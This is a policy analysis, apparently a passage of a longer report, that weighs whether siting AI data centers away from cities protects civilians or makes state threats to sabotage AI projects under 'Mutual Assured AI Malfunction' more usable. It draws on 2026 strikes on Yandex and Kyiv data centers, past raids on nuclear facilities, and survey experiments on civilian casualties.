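The attacks on Russian data centers may have continued into November. In *Восстановление после атак*, Vetokhin (2026) writes of mass attacks in both October and November.

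### Comparing the cases

City populations are approximate.

| Attack | People nearby | Deaths and injuries reported | What civilians lost | Recovery | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, 1 March | Two small, mostly urban countries | No separate count | Banking, payments, deliveries | Some data still missing after six months | To identify the sites' role in supporting enemy forces |
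| Bank Sepah, Tehran, 11 March | City of 9 million | No separate count | Online banking | Unclear | Unclear |
| At least eight data centers, Kyiv, from 23 September | City of 3 million | No separate count | Internet for about 100,000 households in one attack | Unclear | The sites handled military intelligence |
| Yandex, Sasovo, 8 October | Town of 25,000 | None | Websites, file storage, cloud services | Key functions back by 29 October | Retaliation |
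| Yandex, Kaluga, 9 October | City of 330,000 | None at the site, nine injured in the wider attack | More of Yandex's services | Key functions back by 29 October | Retaliation |
| Yandex, Vladimir, 11 October | Suburb of a city of 345,000 | None reported | Payments, taxis and email, plus power for 5,000 residents | Key functions back by 29 October, most local power the same day | Retaliation |

The three Yandex strikes are the easiest to compare, because they had the same attacker and owner and happened in the same week. The reported harm to neighbors was lowest in Sasovo, which has less than a tenth of the population of Kaluga or Vladimir. Supporters of remote siting would expect this, but with only three strikes, it could easily be chance. The number of drones, the air defenses and the exact point of impact also varied, and nobody has linked the injuries in Kaluga to the data center.

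There is much stronger evidence that distance doesn't protect a data center's users. Sasovo is about 200 miles from Moscow, but losing the data center there took down websites all over Russia. People in Kyrgyzstan, more than 1,500 miles from any of the three sites, couldn't order a taxi.

One death matters more than a great many missed taxis, so the distant harm was not necessarily worse. Indirect deaths could also have gone unnoticed. Suppose the outages affected 20 million people for 18 days and raised each person's daily risk of dying by one in ten million. That would mean 36 extra deaths, far too few to stand out in a country where about 5,000 people die every day. These numbers are invented, and the true number of extra deaths could be zero. The example shows only that a lack of reported deaths is weak evidence that distant users weren't harmed.

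### How far the comparison goes

The weapons used may largely explain why few people near the sites were injured. Long-range drones often carry about 50 kilograms of explosive, while a large cruise missile may carry 450. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive, so nine times as much explosive produces the same pressure about 2.1 times as far away and over about 4.3 times the area. In an evenly populated district, roughly four times as many people would face the same danger. A government determined to destroy a gigawatt campus would probably also use more weapons than Ukraine used on the data center at Kaluga, whose design capacity was about 6% of the power of Amazon's campus at New Carlisle.

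The timing probably also limited casualties. The drones struck all three Yandex sites overnight, when few contractors or passers-by would have been around. A daytime attack on a campus with thousands of construction workers could have been much deadlier.

None of the owners appears to have chosen a site to protect civilians in a war. Sasovo had spare factory buildings, and Kaluga had an industrial park. No case involves a large AI campus in open country, so nobody can compare casualties at such a site with those in a city. The strikes in dense parts of Kyiv and Tehran would provide the best comparison, but they have no separate casualty counts.

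Supporters of remote siting also hope that sparing nearby civilians would keep a single peacetime strike from starting a war. These attacks can't show whether it would, because all of them happened during wars in which the two sides were already bombing each other.

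## Would remote siting make threats to attack AI data centers more usable?

Remote siting would probably make threats to attack AI data centers more usable, at least threats of a limited strike by one nuclear power on another. A threat is usable if the government making it would accept the consequences of carrying it out, including civilian deaths. Moving a data center to the desert would prevent most of those deaths. An attack might not become more likely, though, because the builder may also take the threat more seriously and stop before anyone fires.

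### How expected deaths restrain an attacker

Suppose Chinese leaders conclude that an American company is close to superintelligence and that hackers can no longer slow it down, so their generals propose a missile strike. If the campus is in a suburb, the strike might kill hundreds of people in their homes. An American president could hardly avoid a severe response, and much of the world would support one. If the campus is in a desert, the generals can describe the strike as the destruction of some computers, and a leader who wants to refuse has one less good reason to do so.

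The objection is serious because an attack on a nuclear power's territory is extremely dangerous even if it kills nobody nearby. Suppose an attack near a city would kill 2,000 people, an attack on a remote campus would kill 50, and either would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a nuclear war that kills 50 million. The risk of war adds 50,000 expected deaths to each attack, far more than the 1,950 lives that remote siting would save near the site. If moving the campus doubles the yearly chance of attack from 1% to 2%, expected deaths rise from 520 a year to about 1,000.

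Supporters of remote siting can answer that fewer deaths make retaliation less likely. In these invented numbers, moving the campus doubles the chance of attack, so it would have to roughly halve the chance that an attack leads to nuclear war to keep the overall risk of nuclear war from rising. But fear of retaliation deters attackers, so whatever remote siting does to limit escalation also makes a strike look safer to the government considering it.

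### The same argument about nuclear weapons

Critics of counterforce made this objection to the no-cities doctrine in the 1960s. It came up again in the late 1970s over the neutron bomb, a warhead meant to kill Soviet tank crews with radiation while doing less blast damage to nearby West German towns. Opponents said a commander would be more tempted to use it. Supporters said Moscow would be more likely to believe NATO would use it, and so less likely to attack. President Carter postponed production in 1978.

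The United States had a similar argument after the Pentagon proposed a low-yield warhead for its submarine missiles in 2018. Critics feared that a president would find a small warhead easier to fire and that nobody could keep the resulting war small. The Pentagon worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon, believing Washington would not respond with a huge one, and argued that a smaller American warhead would make the threat of a response believable.

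Both sides in these disputes could agree that the weapon was easier to use, but they disagreed about how the enemy would react. Remote siting raises the same question, except that NATO wanted to make its own threats more usable. A government that moves its data centers away from population centers makes its rival's threats more usable, because an attack would kill fewer civilians.

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) don't appear to have made this objection to remote siting. Some writers make a similar point but treat easier attacks as the purpose of the policy. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi describes distant data centers as one way to allow limited escalation, and contrasts this with states that have deliberately placed military targets among civilians. Delaney recommends remote sites, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure,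 to people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. Delaney argues that sabotage would then kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation.

### A threat nobody would carry out

The main reply to the objection is that threatening to bomb a data center won't stop anybody from building superintelligence if no government would ever do it. A usable threat may not have to be carried out, because it may prevent the project that would have provoked the attack.

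*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, divides the credibility of a threat into capability and will. Capability is the technical means to carry out the threat, and will is the resolve to do so despite the consequences for oneself. Remote siting mainly affects will.

Many critics think states lack the will to carry out such a threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data center would presumably be worse. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and an American government that knew this could ignore their threats. If these critics are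 right, remote siting would probably make MAIM work slightly better, because it removes one reason to doubt the threat, the likely harm to nearby civilians.

Remote siting may make such threats only slightly more usable, though. If fear of nuclear war dominates the decision whether to attack, a few hundred deaths near the site will not change it much, and remote siting would neither encourage attacks nor strengthen deterrence. The objection and the reply both assume that an attacker cares a lot about those deaths. History and opinion surveys offer some evidence on whether that is true.

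Remote siting also does little to increase an attacker's capability. In a 2025 piece for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that the threat of attack was not credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But very large campuses could shorten the target list. In the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Vogt and Kollars describe plans for a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana and a 40,000-acre campus in rural Utah, and warn that such projects concentrate enormous value in a handful of fixed sites. If cheap rural land leads companies to build fewer and bigger campuses, remote siting could make each strike more rewarding as well as less deadly.

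A threat can also become usable without becoming credible. The blogger thezvi counts a real threat that the other side doesn't believe among the central ways MAIM could fail. American officials have some reason to doubt Chinese threats, since Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to little. An American company may also build in the desert because power is available there, without anyone in Washington noticing that a Chinese strike has become easier to consider. The builder would then continue as before while China became more willing to attack, which is the worst combination for civilians.

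In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on milder sabotage to correct such mistakes. This is plausible if the builder notices the hacking and traces it, but the builder may mistake subtle sabotage of a training run for a bug.

### A worked example

An attack pays, from the attacker's point of view, if

*G* > *M* + *D* + *S* + *E*

*G* is the expected gain from disrupting the project. *M* is the military cost, *D* and *S* are how heavily the attacker counts civilian deaths and lost civilian services against attacking, and *E* is the risk of escalation. The numbers below are invented, and *G* is 60 in each case.

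| Data center | Military cost | Civilian deaths | Lost services | Escalation risk | Total cost | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a city, training only | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 80 | No |
| Remote, training only | 10 | 2 | 0 | 30 | 42 | Yes |
| Remote, also runs civilian services | 10 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 67 | No |

Moving the training site away from the city makes an attack worthwhile. Adding civilian services to the remote site deters the attacker again, but only because an attack would then harm distant hospital patients and bank customers instead of people living nearby. A government that separates civilian services from AI training, which would otherwise be sensible, loses this deterrent.

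The loss of civilian services may not restrain every attacker. Russia's talk of a "digital detox" in Ukraine suggests that it didn't see cutting off civilians as a drawback. If the attacker counts the loss of services as a gain of 25, its total gain rises to 85, and an attack is worthwhile even near the city, where it would lose 80.

Remote siting changes a rival's decision about whether to attack a training site only if the rival's gain from the attack is between 42 and 80. In that range, the rival would attack a remote site but not one near a city. Below 42 it attacks neither, and above 80 it attacks either one, so moving the site saves lives without making an attack more likely. A government that expected superintelligence to end its independence might well value an attack at more than 80. If remote siting also cut the escalation risk from 30 to 15, the threshold for attacking the remote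 site would fall from 42 to 27, and more rivals would find an attack worthwhile.

### How much time would an attack buy?

The gain from an attack depends largely on how long it delays the project. Destroying chips may cause less delay than it seems, because factories keep making more. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year. If the stock is 1 today, it will be 3^*t* after *t* years. An attack that destroys 90% of today's chips but spares the factories reduces this to 3^*t* − 0.9. The stock returns to 1 in about seven months, and reaches 3 about three months later than the one year it would have taken without the attack.

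A more detailed computer model of strikes on American and Chinese AI chips supports the same conclusion. Destroying as much as 90% of a country's existing chips hardly changed its timetable. Attacking the few plants that make and package advanced chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. But this worked best years in advance, when a government would have the least evidence that it needed to attack. Once the defender had installed most of the chips it needed, bombing the plants achieved little.

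The strongest attack in the model destroyed chips and factories together, then kept destroying 90% of new chips as they arrived. Even this attack caused a delay of at most three years if it began in the last year before superintelligence. Delays across the scenarios ranged from roughly one to five years. A meaningful delay required strikes on several dozen targets.

The defender could recover some of that time by taking chips from other companies and giving them to its leading developer. In the model, giving that developer 90% of the surviving chips nearly cancelled the effect of a large attack. After a smaller attack, the developer could end up with more chips than it would have had in peacetime. But the model also has the country building at the planned pace after an attack. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure another campus after missiles destroyed the last one, so the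 real delay could be longer unless the government stepped in.

Other estimates are rougher. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes for MIRI, neither cyberattacks nor missile strikes ever stopped AI development altogether. Delaney thinks a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set development back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across a continent. Remote siting would not protect against such an attack.

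Location would matter more to an attacker who had to hit several dozen targets. If 40 strikes each killed 500 neighbors, 20,000 people would die, compared with 2,000 if the campuses were remote and each strike killed 50 staff. But 40 missile strikes on American soil would probably mean war in either case. A rival that wanted a long delay would also want to hit chip factories, and a rule about data centers wouldn't move the many important ones that are in or near Taiwanese cities.

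MIRI argues that the prospect of a short delay from sabotage won't deter a state hoping for permanent dominance, so rivals would have to escalate to threats of punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping superintelligence, because a state that expects attacks has to spend money protecting its project, which leaves less for research. They add that the state may choose less dangerous methods if rivals threaten only the riskiest ones.

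Both points seem right. A two-year delay could be very valuable if governments used it to negotiate or to make AI safer, but an attack is a bad way to start negotiations. If the delay is short, the gain in the example could fall below 42, and then nobody would attack the remote site either. A desperate rival might still decide that a two-year delay is worth the risk.

### What the builder does next

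A government whose remote campus has become a tempting target can try to make an attack less worthwhile. In the example, air defenses would be enough if they raised the military cost of an attack from 10 to more than 28.

It could also split the campus. With two remote sites, each worth 30 to the attacker, destroying one isn't worthwhile, but destroying both is, because the gain of 60 exceeds the total downside of 54 (20 military, 4 from deaths and 30 from escalation risk). With three sites, the downside of destroying all of them rises to 66, and no attack is worthwhile. This assumes that three sites can train a model as well as one can and that the attacker faces the same escalation risk however many it hits.

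Mazarr favors dispersing and defending AI infrastructure for similar reasons. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States can get through the transition to AGI whoever leads. These measures work against MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

The builder could instead give up the dangerous project, as supporters of MAIM hope. Suppose the rival's gain from attacking is 60 in nine cases out of ten and 100 in the tenth, when it fears for its survival. With those gains, it attacks a dangerous project near a city 10% of the time and a remote one every time. Suppose also that builders near cities feel safe and go ahead 90% of the time, while builders at remote sites go ahead 10% of the time. The chance of attack is then 9% near the city (0.9 ×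 0.1) and 10% at the remote site (0.1 × 1).

If an attack itself still does 40 units of harm to civilians near the city and 2 at the remote site, and retaliation adds an average of 20 in each case, the totals are 60 and 22. Expected harm is then 5.4 near the city and 2.2 at the remote site, so remote siting more than halves it even though the attacker is far more willing to strike.

That result depends on threats deterring builders. If builders go ahead at remote sites half the time, expected harm there rises to 11, about twice the figure for the city. Expected harm is equal in the two places if builders go ahead at remote sites about 25% of the time.

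### False alarms

Deterrence can't prevent an attack on a builder who isn't doing anything dangerous, because there is no project to give up. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which one government starts hiding its most advanced AI work and its rival wrongly concludes that the work is in a particular data center. To keep its threats believable, the rival considers firing missiles at the building and risks a nuclear war.

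The example so far leaves out false alarms. If the rival wrongly suspects one innocent builder in six and acts on false suspicions as it would on true ones, false alarms add 15 percentage points to the chance of attack at remote sites, where 90% of builders are innocent. They add less than 0.2 points near cities, where few builders are innocent and the rival usually holds back.

| Assumption | Chance of attack near a city | Chance of attack at a remote site | Expected harm near a city | Expected harm at a remote site |
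|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote builders go ahead 10% of the time | 9% | 10% | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Remote builders go ahead 50% of the time | 9% | 50% | 5.4 | 11 |
| Remote builders go ahead 10% of the time, and the rival wrongly suspects one innocent builder in six | 9.2% | 25% | 5.5 | 5.5 |

At that rate of false alarms, remote siting has no net benefit. It would still help if false alarms were rarer, and it would do harm if they were more common. Nobody knows the real rate, but there are reasons to think it could be high. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that governments will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM paper admits. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.

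Inspections would help, and the MAIM proposal calls for them. MIRI considers the argument circular because the threat of attack is supposed to persuade a rival to accept inspectors, but without inspectors, the government making the threat can't tell whether the rival has crossed the line. That government could avoid this circularity by threatening something unrelated to AI, but that looks a lot like blackmail.

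Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Vague threats can discourage a builder who is unsure how far to go, but they are less help to an innocent builder, who may not know there is anything to explain.

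A government that doubts its intelligence reports has a strong reason to delay an attack on a data center near a city. If data centers are remote, something else has to provide that reason, such as a hotline, an inspection, or a rule that milder steps on the escalation ladder come first.

### Would the rival attack anyway?

Remote siting looks better if a rival that had no target away from civilians would do something more violent rather than nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect something more violent. They say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence, and that states will feel pressure to attack whether or not anyone gives that pressure a name. If a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models, it might prefer outright preventive war, which would be much worse than a limited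 strike on a remote campus.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect MAIM itself to add to the danger. Each side would watch the other almost obsessively for signs of a breakthrough, which could create what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

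Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment makes an attack seem necessary. On that view, the gain from destroying one campus would usually be low, and remote siting would tempt few attackers. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about a fast intelligence recursion, the gain could be very high, and placing the data center in a city would not protect it for long. The objection to remote siting is most serious between these cases, where a rival is worried enough to consider an attack but could still decide against one.

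thezvi says that preventive strikes have been rare even when they made strategic sense, and doubts that China would take superintelligence seriously enough in time. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

Taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. By the same figures, there is a 17% chance that China acts and the United States presses on. Much of China's action might then be hacking, but repeated missile strikes are most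 likely in this case, and it would matter most here that few people lived near the targets.

Delaney's advice for those who would rather race includes protecting data centers and promising severe retaliation, but not building them in remote places. A government could build remotely and promise retaliation too. In the worked example, if a believable promise raised the escalation risk from 30 to 50, the cost of attacking the remote site would rise to 62, just above the gain of 60. The neighbors would be safer and the rival would again hold back. But the threat to attack a dangerous AI project would also be weaker, and if the rival attacked anyway, the government would have promised to start a much larger war.

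## Have states attacked more readily when few civilians would die?

States have sometimes attacked more readily when few civilians would die, but the number of civilians at risk has rarely decided whether they attacked. The closest historical parallel to bombing an AI data center is bombing a nuclear facility, and states have done that mainly when they felt very threatened and did not expect disastrous retaliation. Attackers who worried about civilians sometimes changed the timing of an attack but still went ahead. In surveys, people support an attack less when more civilians would die, but the effect is often modest.

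### Attacks that went ahead

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. In one of the earliest, in February 1944, saboteurs sank a Norwegian ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. They chose a Sunday sailing because fewer people would be on board, but fourteen Norwegian civilians still died.

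Israel also chose a Sunday, 7 June 1981, to bomb Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin's government said it had expected the foreign technicians to be away that day. It also said it had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and no Israeli government could have ordered that. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian.

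If Begin's government was telling the truth, Osirak is good evidence that low civilian casualties make an attack easier to order. But it gave this explanation while much of the world was condemning the raid, so it had a reason to sound humane. Begin also faced an election three weeks later. The main reason he gave for the raid was Israel's survival, since he believed that an Iraqi bomb could mean another Holocaust. And during the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the same complex even though it had a working research reactor.

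Osirak also suggests a risk that critics of remote siting could cite. Israel had a reason to attack sooner because a later strike could have killed more civilians. A rival that also wanted to spare civilians might hurry to bomb a new AI campus before hospitals came to depend on it, or before its owner moved the chips into a city.

The reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar, in the desert beside the Euphrates, is a better test because two governments considered attacking it. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been militarily straightforward, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would create "severe blowback". American intelligence agencies also had little confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons program. Israel bombed the reactor that September,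 before it began operating.

Israel and the United States were considering the same desert reactor, so the number of people nearby can't explain why they decided differently. Few civilians would have died whichever country attacked, but that was not enough to persuade Bush to strike. Israel was Syria's neighbor, had fought several wars with it, and had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb.

The aftermath gives some support to the idea that remote siting limits escalation. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed what was left of the site. Israel did not officially admit the raid for more than ten years, and few foreign leaders condemned it. No nearby residents had died, so the Syrian government could pretend that nothing important had happened. A government that lost a gigawatt campus would find this much harder, because anyone could see the damage in commercial satellite images.

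The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were less restrained, as neither Israel nor the United States limited itself to targets in unpopulated areas. Israel began the attacks, and the United States joined on 21 June by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Fordow is inside a mountain, but the Isfahan complex is just outside a city of about two million people. Israeli forces also killed nuclear scientists in their homes in Tehran, along with some of their relatives and neighbors.

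Israel did not attack the working nuclear power station at Bushehr, where damage could have spread radioactive material around the Persian Gulf. But Bushehr was also much less useful for making weapons than the other sites and had Russian staff, so concern for civilians may have played only a small part in that decision. The attacks on Iranian sites in 2026 are even harder to interpret because they were part of a wider war in which American and Israeli forces also struck data centers in Tehran.

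### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann, the options included Taiwanese saboteurs and even tactical nuclear weapons, which suggests that saving Chinese lives was not the main concern. A 1964 State Department study advised the Johnson administration against an attack, on the grounds that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify the political damage and military risks. That September, Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.

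China tested its first bomb a month later at Lop Nur, in one of the emptiest deserts in the world. The test site's remoteness had not been enough to prompt an attack, but some of China's nuclear plants were near large cities, so a full campaign could have killed many people.

Expected deaths mattered much more in 1994, when the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Secretary of Defense William Perry was confident that American aircraft could destroy it without releasing radioactive material. But North Korea could have responded by attacking South Korea, and American commanders expected hundreds of thousands of casualties if that led to war. The people most at risk were in and around Seoul, so putting the reactor in a less populated area would have changed little. A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

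India came closer to attacking in the 1980s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared international condemnation, among other things. Foreign governments would probably condemn an attack more strongly if it killed many civilians, so this case gives the objection to remote siting some indirect support.

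The clearest example of a leader citing a death toll is Donald Trump's decision to call off strikes on Iran in June 2019, which did not involve nuclear facilities. He said he stopped them after hearing that about 150 people would probably die, which he thought was disproportionate because Iran had only shot down an unmanned drone. In 2025 Trump bombed Iran to destroy its nuclear program. He may have cared about the deaths in both cases, but he thought much more was at stake in 2025.

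### What predicted an attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied a much larger set of cases. They collected all the instances they identified between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely.

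States were more likely to attack a rival's nuclear program under three conditions: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target state, and very different foreign policy interests. All three would make a state more afraid of what its rival might do with a bomb. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

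This is surprising, because the American government gave up on attacking China and North Korea partly out of fear of the military consequences, and India worried about condemnation. Fuhrmann and Kreps's data include attacks that governments seriously considered as well as attacks they carried out, which may explain some of the difference. An analysis that puts both in one category can't show why Indira Gandhi changed her mind at the last minute.

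The size of the effects is also uncertain. Past violent conflict clearly makes an attack more likely, but its estimated coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, an entry in a database of replications, records that other researchers reran the analysis on the original data and got the same estimate, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't add any new cases.

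None of the three conditions concerns how many people live near the target, so the study doesn't rule out that having fewer people nearby encourages attacks. It does suggest that hostility and fear matter a great deal. If the same pattern applied to AI, the United States would be more likely to attack a Chinese data center than China would be to attack an American one, because China has the more autocratic government. But both countries have nuclear weapons, and the study covers only target countries without them.

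### What surveys find about civilian deaths

Unlike historical cases, survey experiments can isolate the effect of civilian deaths. Researchers give randomly chosen groups the same story with different death tolls, then compare how many people support an attack. No published survey appears to cover bombing an AI data center, but one covers a fairly similar case.

Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, surveyed about 2,000 Americans and more than 2,000 Britons in 2010. In one experiment, respondents read that their government was considering air strikes on Iran's Bushehr nuclear facility, which the story described as being in a populated area. An expert in the story predicted 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilian deaths and a delay to Iran's weapons program of either one year or ten. Respondents then rated their support for the strikes from 0 to 6. These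 were the average changes:

| Change in the story | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths instead of 50 | −0.24 | −0.20 |
| 5,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| 50,000 deaths instead of 50 | −0.36 | −0.52 |
| Ten-year delay instead of one | +0.17 | +0.27 |

The step from 50 to 500 deaths is probably the most relevant to data centers. It lowered the average by 0.24, equivalent to about one American in four moving down one point on the scale. That is a small change, but it is at least as large as the effect of delaying Iran's program by nine more years.

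Most of the fall in American support came with the first few hundred extra deaths. If leaders react the same way, moving a data center from a suburb to a desert could affect their decision more than moving it from a big city to a suburb.

The researchers expected people to accept more deaths if the attack would delay Iran's program for longer, but found no sign of this. In a separate British experiment, support fell roughly half as fast when the predicted deaths were foreign civilians as when they were British troops, though the evidence for that difference was weak.

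People seem to care even less about foreign civilians when their own troops are at risk. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started. The president could order an invasion that would kill 20,000 more American troops or try to force a surrender by bombing an Iranian city. According to a summary from CISAC, the Stanford center where Sagan works, 60% approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the same share approved when the expected toll was two million.

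The number of deaths did have some effect, since respondents preferred the bombing to the invasion at 100,000 deaths but not at two million (Preble, 2017, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*). Some of the support for the bombing seems to have come from anger. When the researchers added a peace deal that would have let Iran's supreme leader remain as a purely spiritual figure, about 41% chose the deal and 40% still chose the bomb.

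Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for protecting noncombatants is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". But a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva reports that the result on saturation bombing reversed in a repeat of the study that reminded people of the Geneva Conventions. Preble also doubts that Americans would be as harsh if their own country had started the fighting. A peacetime attack on a rival's data center would start the fighting, so this survey probably overstates how easily people would accept civilian deaths in such an attack.

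*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extends the same scenario with 2,957 American participants. Support for the bomb grew with the number of American troops it would save, but support for killing two million Iranians was substantial even when the alternative was losing only 100 troops. The researchers then showed everyone the ground war and both bombs side by side. They found that people who are appalled by a strike that kills thousands may support it as a "lesser evil" when it is presented next to one that kills millions.

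This could matter for remote siting if only some of a country's data centers are remote. Generals might offer a leader two plans, one to bomb a data center in a suburb and the other to bomb one in a desert. The desert plan could look acceptable mainly because the suburban one looks so bad.

Allison, Herzog and Sukin found a larger effect of civilian deaths in *Too brutal for war* (2026). They asked 1,046 Americans about military strikes that differed at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. The number of deaths influenced support more than any other feature, though people may pay more attention to a death toll in a short list of features than in a news story. Respondents liked cyberattacks best and conventional strikes second, and often supported a strike with a weapon they liked even when another option would have killed fewer people.

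*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) puts more weight on effectiveness. Americans in its experiment were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Those who objected seemed to fear mainly that other countries would later use them against the United States or its allies. A leader might hesitate to bomb a data center, wherever it was, out of a similar fear, especially if the leader's own country had more data centers to lose.

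Leaders don't have to follow public opinion, but it can influence them. Allison and colleagues cite research in which politicians changed their views after seeing polls, and in which public resistance made military officers more reluctant to recommend force. Trump ordered strikes on Iran in 2025 even though more Americans disapproved than approved of them, according to a YouGov poll reported by Mahoning Matters, and most thought they could lead to a wider war. None of these experiments surveyed people in China, whose leaders would decide whether to attack in the case that most worries American planners.

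### What the choice of data centers in 2026 suggests

In 2026, attackers hit data centers near civilians, including some in Kyiv and Tehran. The civilians' presence did not prevent these attacks, though it may have deterred others.

But these were wartime attacks, and a government deciding whether to fire the first missile of a conflict has much more reason to worry about a few hundred deaths. The drones' small warheads may also have led the attackers to expect few deaths among people living nearby.

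The pattern of targets is hard to interpret too. Ukraine hit three Yandex data centers well outside Moscow, which could reflect a preference for less crowded places or, just as plausibly, Moscow's strong air defenses. A proper test would count every data center within the attackers' range, including those they didn't attack, and compare how often they hit crowded and isolated sites with similar defenses and military value. For example, if an attacker hit eight of 40 urban sites within range and four of ten rural ones, most of the sites hit would be urban, but rural sites would have been hit at twice the rate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for 2026.

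Ukraine's strikes suggest that, contrary to a common assumption, states with nuclear weapons also have to fear this kind of attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and it bombed data centers in Russia, which has thousands of nuclear weapons. Similarly, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex in the Negev desert, in 1991, but missed. In both cases the two sides were already fighting.

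Peacetime attacks on nuclear powers matter most for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but there is much less evidence about them. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Soviets never attacked, although China's test site was in an almost empty desert and its nuclear arsenal was tiny compared with theirs.

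## What other measures could protect civilians, and do they work with remote siting?

Several other measures could protect civilians, and most of them work with remote siting. Backing up essential services and hosting them separately from AI training would prevent harm that distance can't. Spreading AI capacity over many sites or burying it protects the owner's investment more than the people nearby, and can make remote siting more expensive.

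| Measure | Harm it mainly reduces | Main cost | Effect on remote siting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI training apart from civilian computing | Loss of everyday services | Less flexible use of chips | Helps, but makes an attack less costly |
| Keep military work off commercial clouds | Attacks on machines that civilians use | Separate buildings for the armed forces | Helps |
| Back up essential services elsewhere | Lost data and long outages | Storage, spare machines and testing | Helps |
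| Spread capacity out or put it underground | Damage to the AI capacity itself | More power lines and slower construction | Often hinders |
| Agree to leave some data centers alone | Attacks on the protected sites | Inspections and the risk of cheating | Helps if training happens elsewhere |

### Keeping AI training apart from civilian computing

Russians lost taxi and payment services in October 2026 partly because Yandex ran them at the same sites as its AI supercomputers. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose data centers that contain only AI computing, which would have prevented some of this disruption. Their aim is to let rival governments check each other's AI work. An inspector who measures a building's power use learns little if ordinary servers there also use a lot of power. Other governments could also shut down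 a forbidden AI project without shutting down unrelated services. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea as highly feasible within one to two years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is more cautious. Governments would only "aim to avoid" mixing AI chips with other hardware. According to the commentary, such mixing is common, and ending it could be more trouble than inspecting mixed sites.

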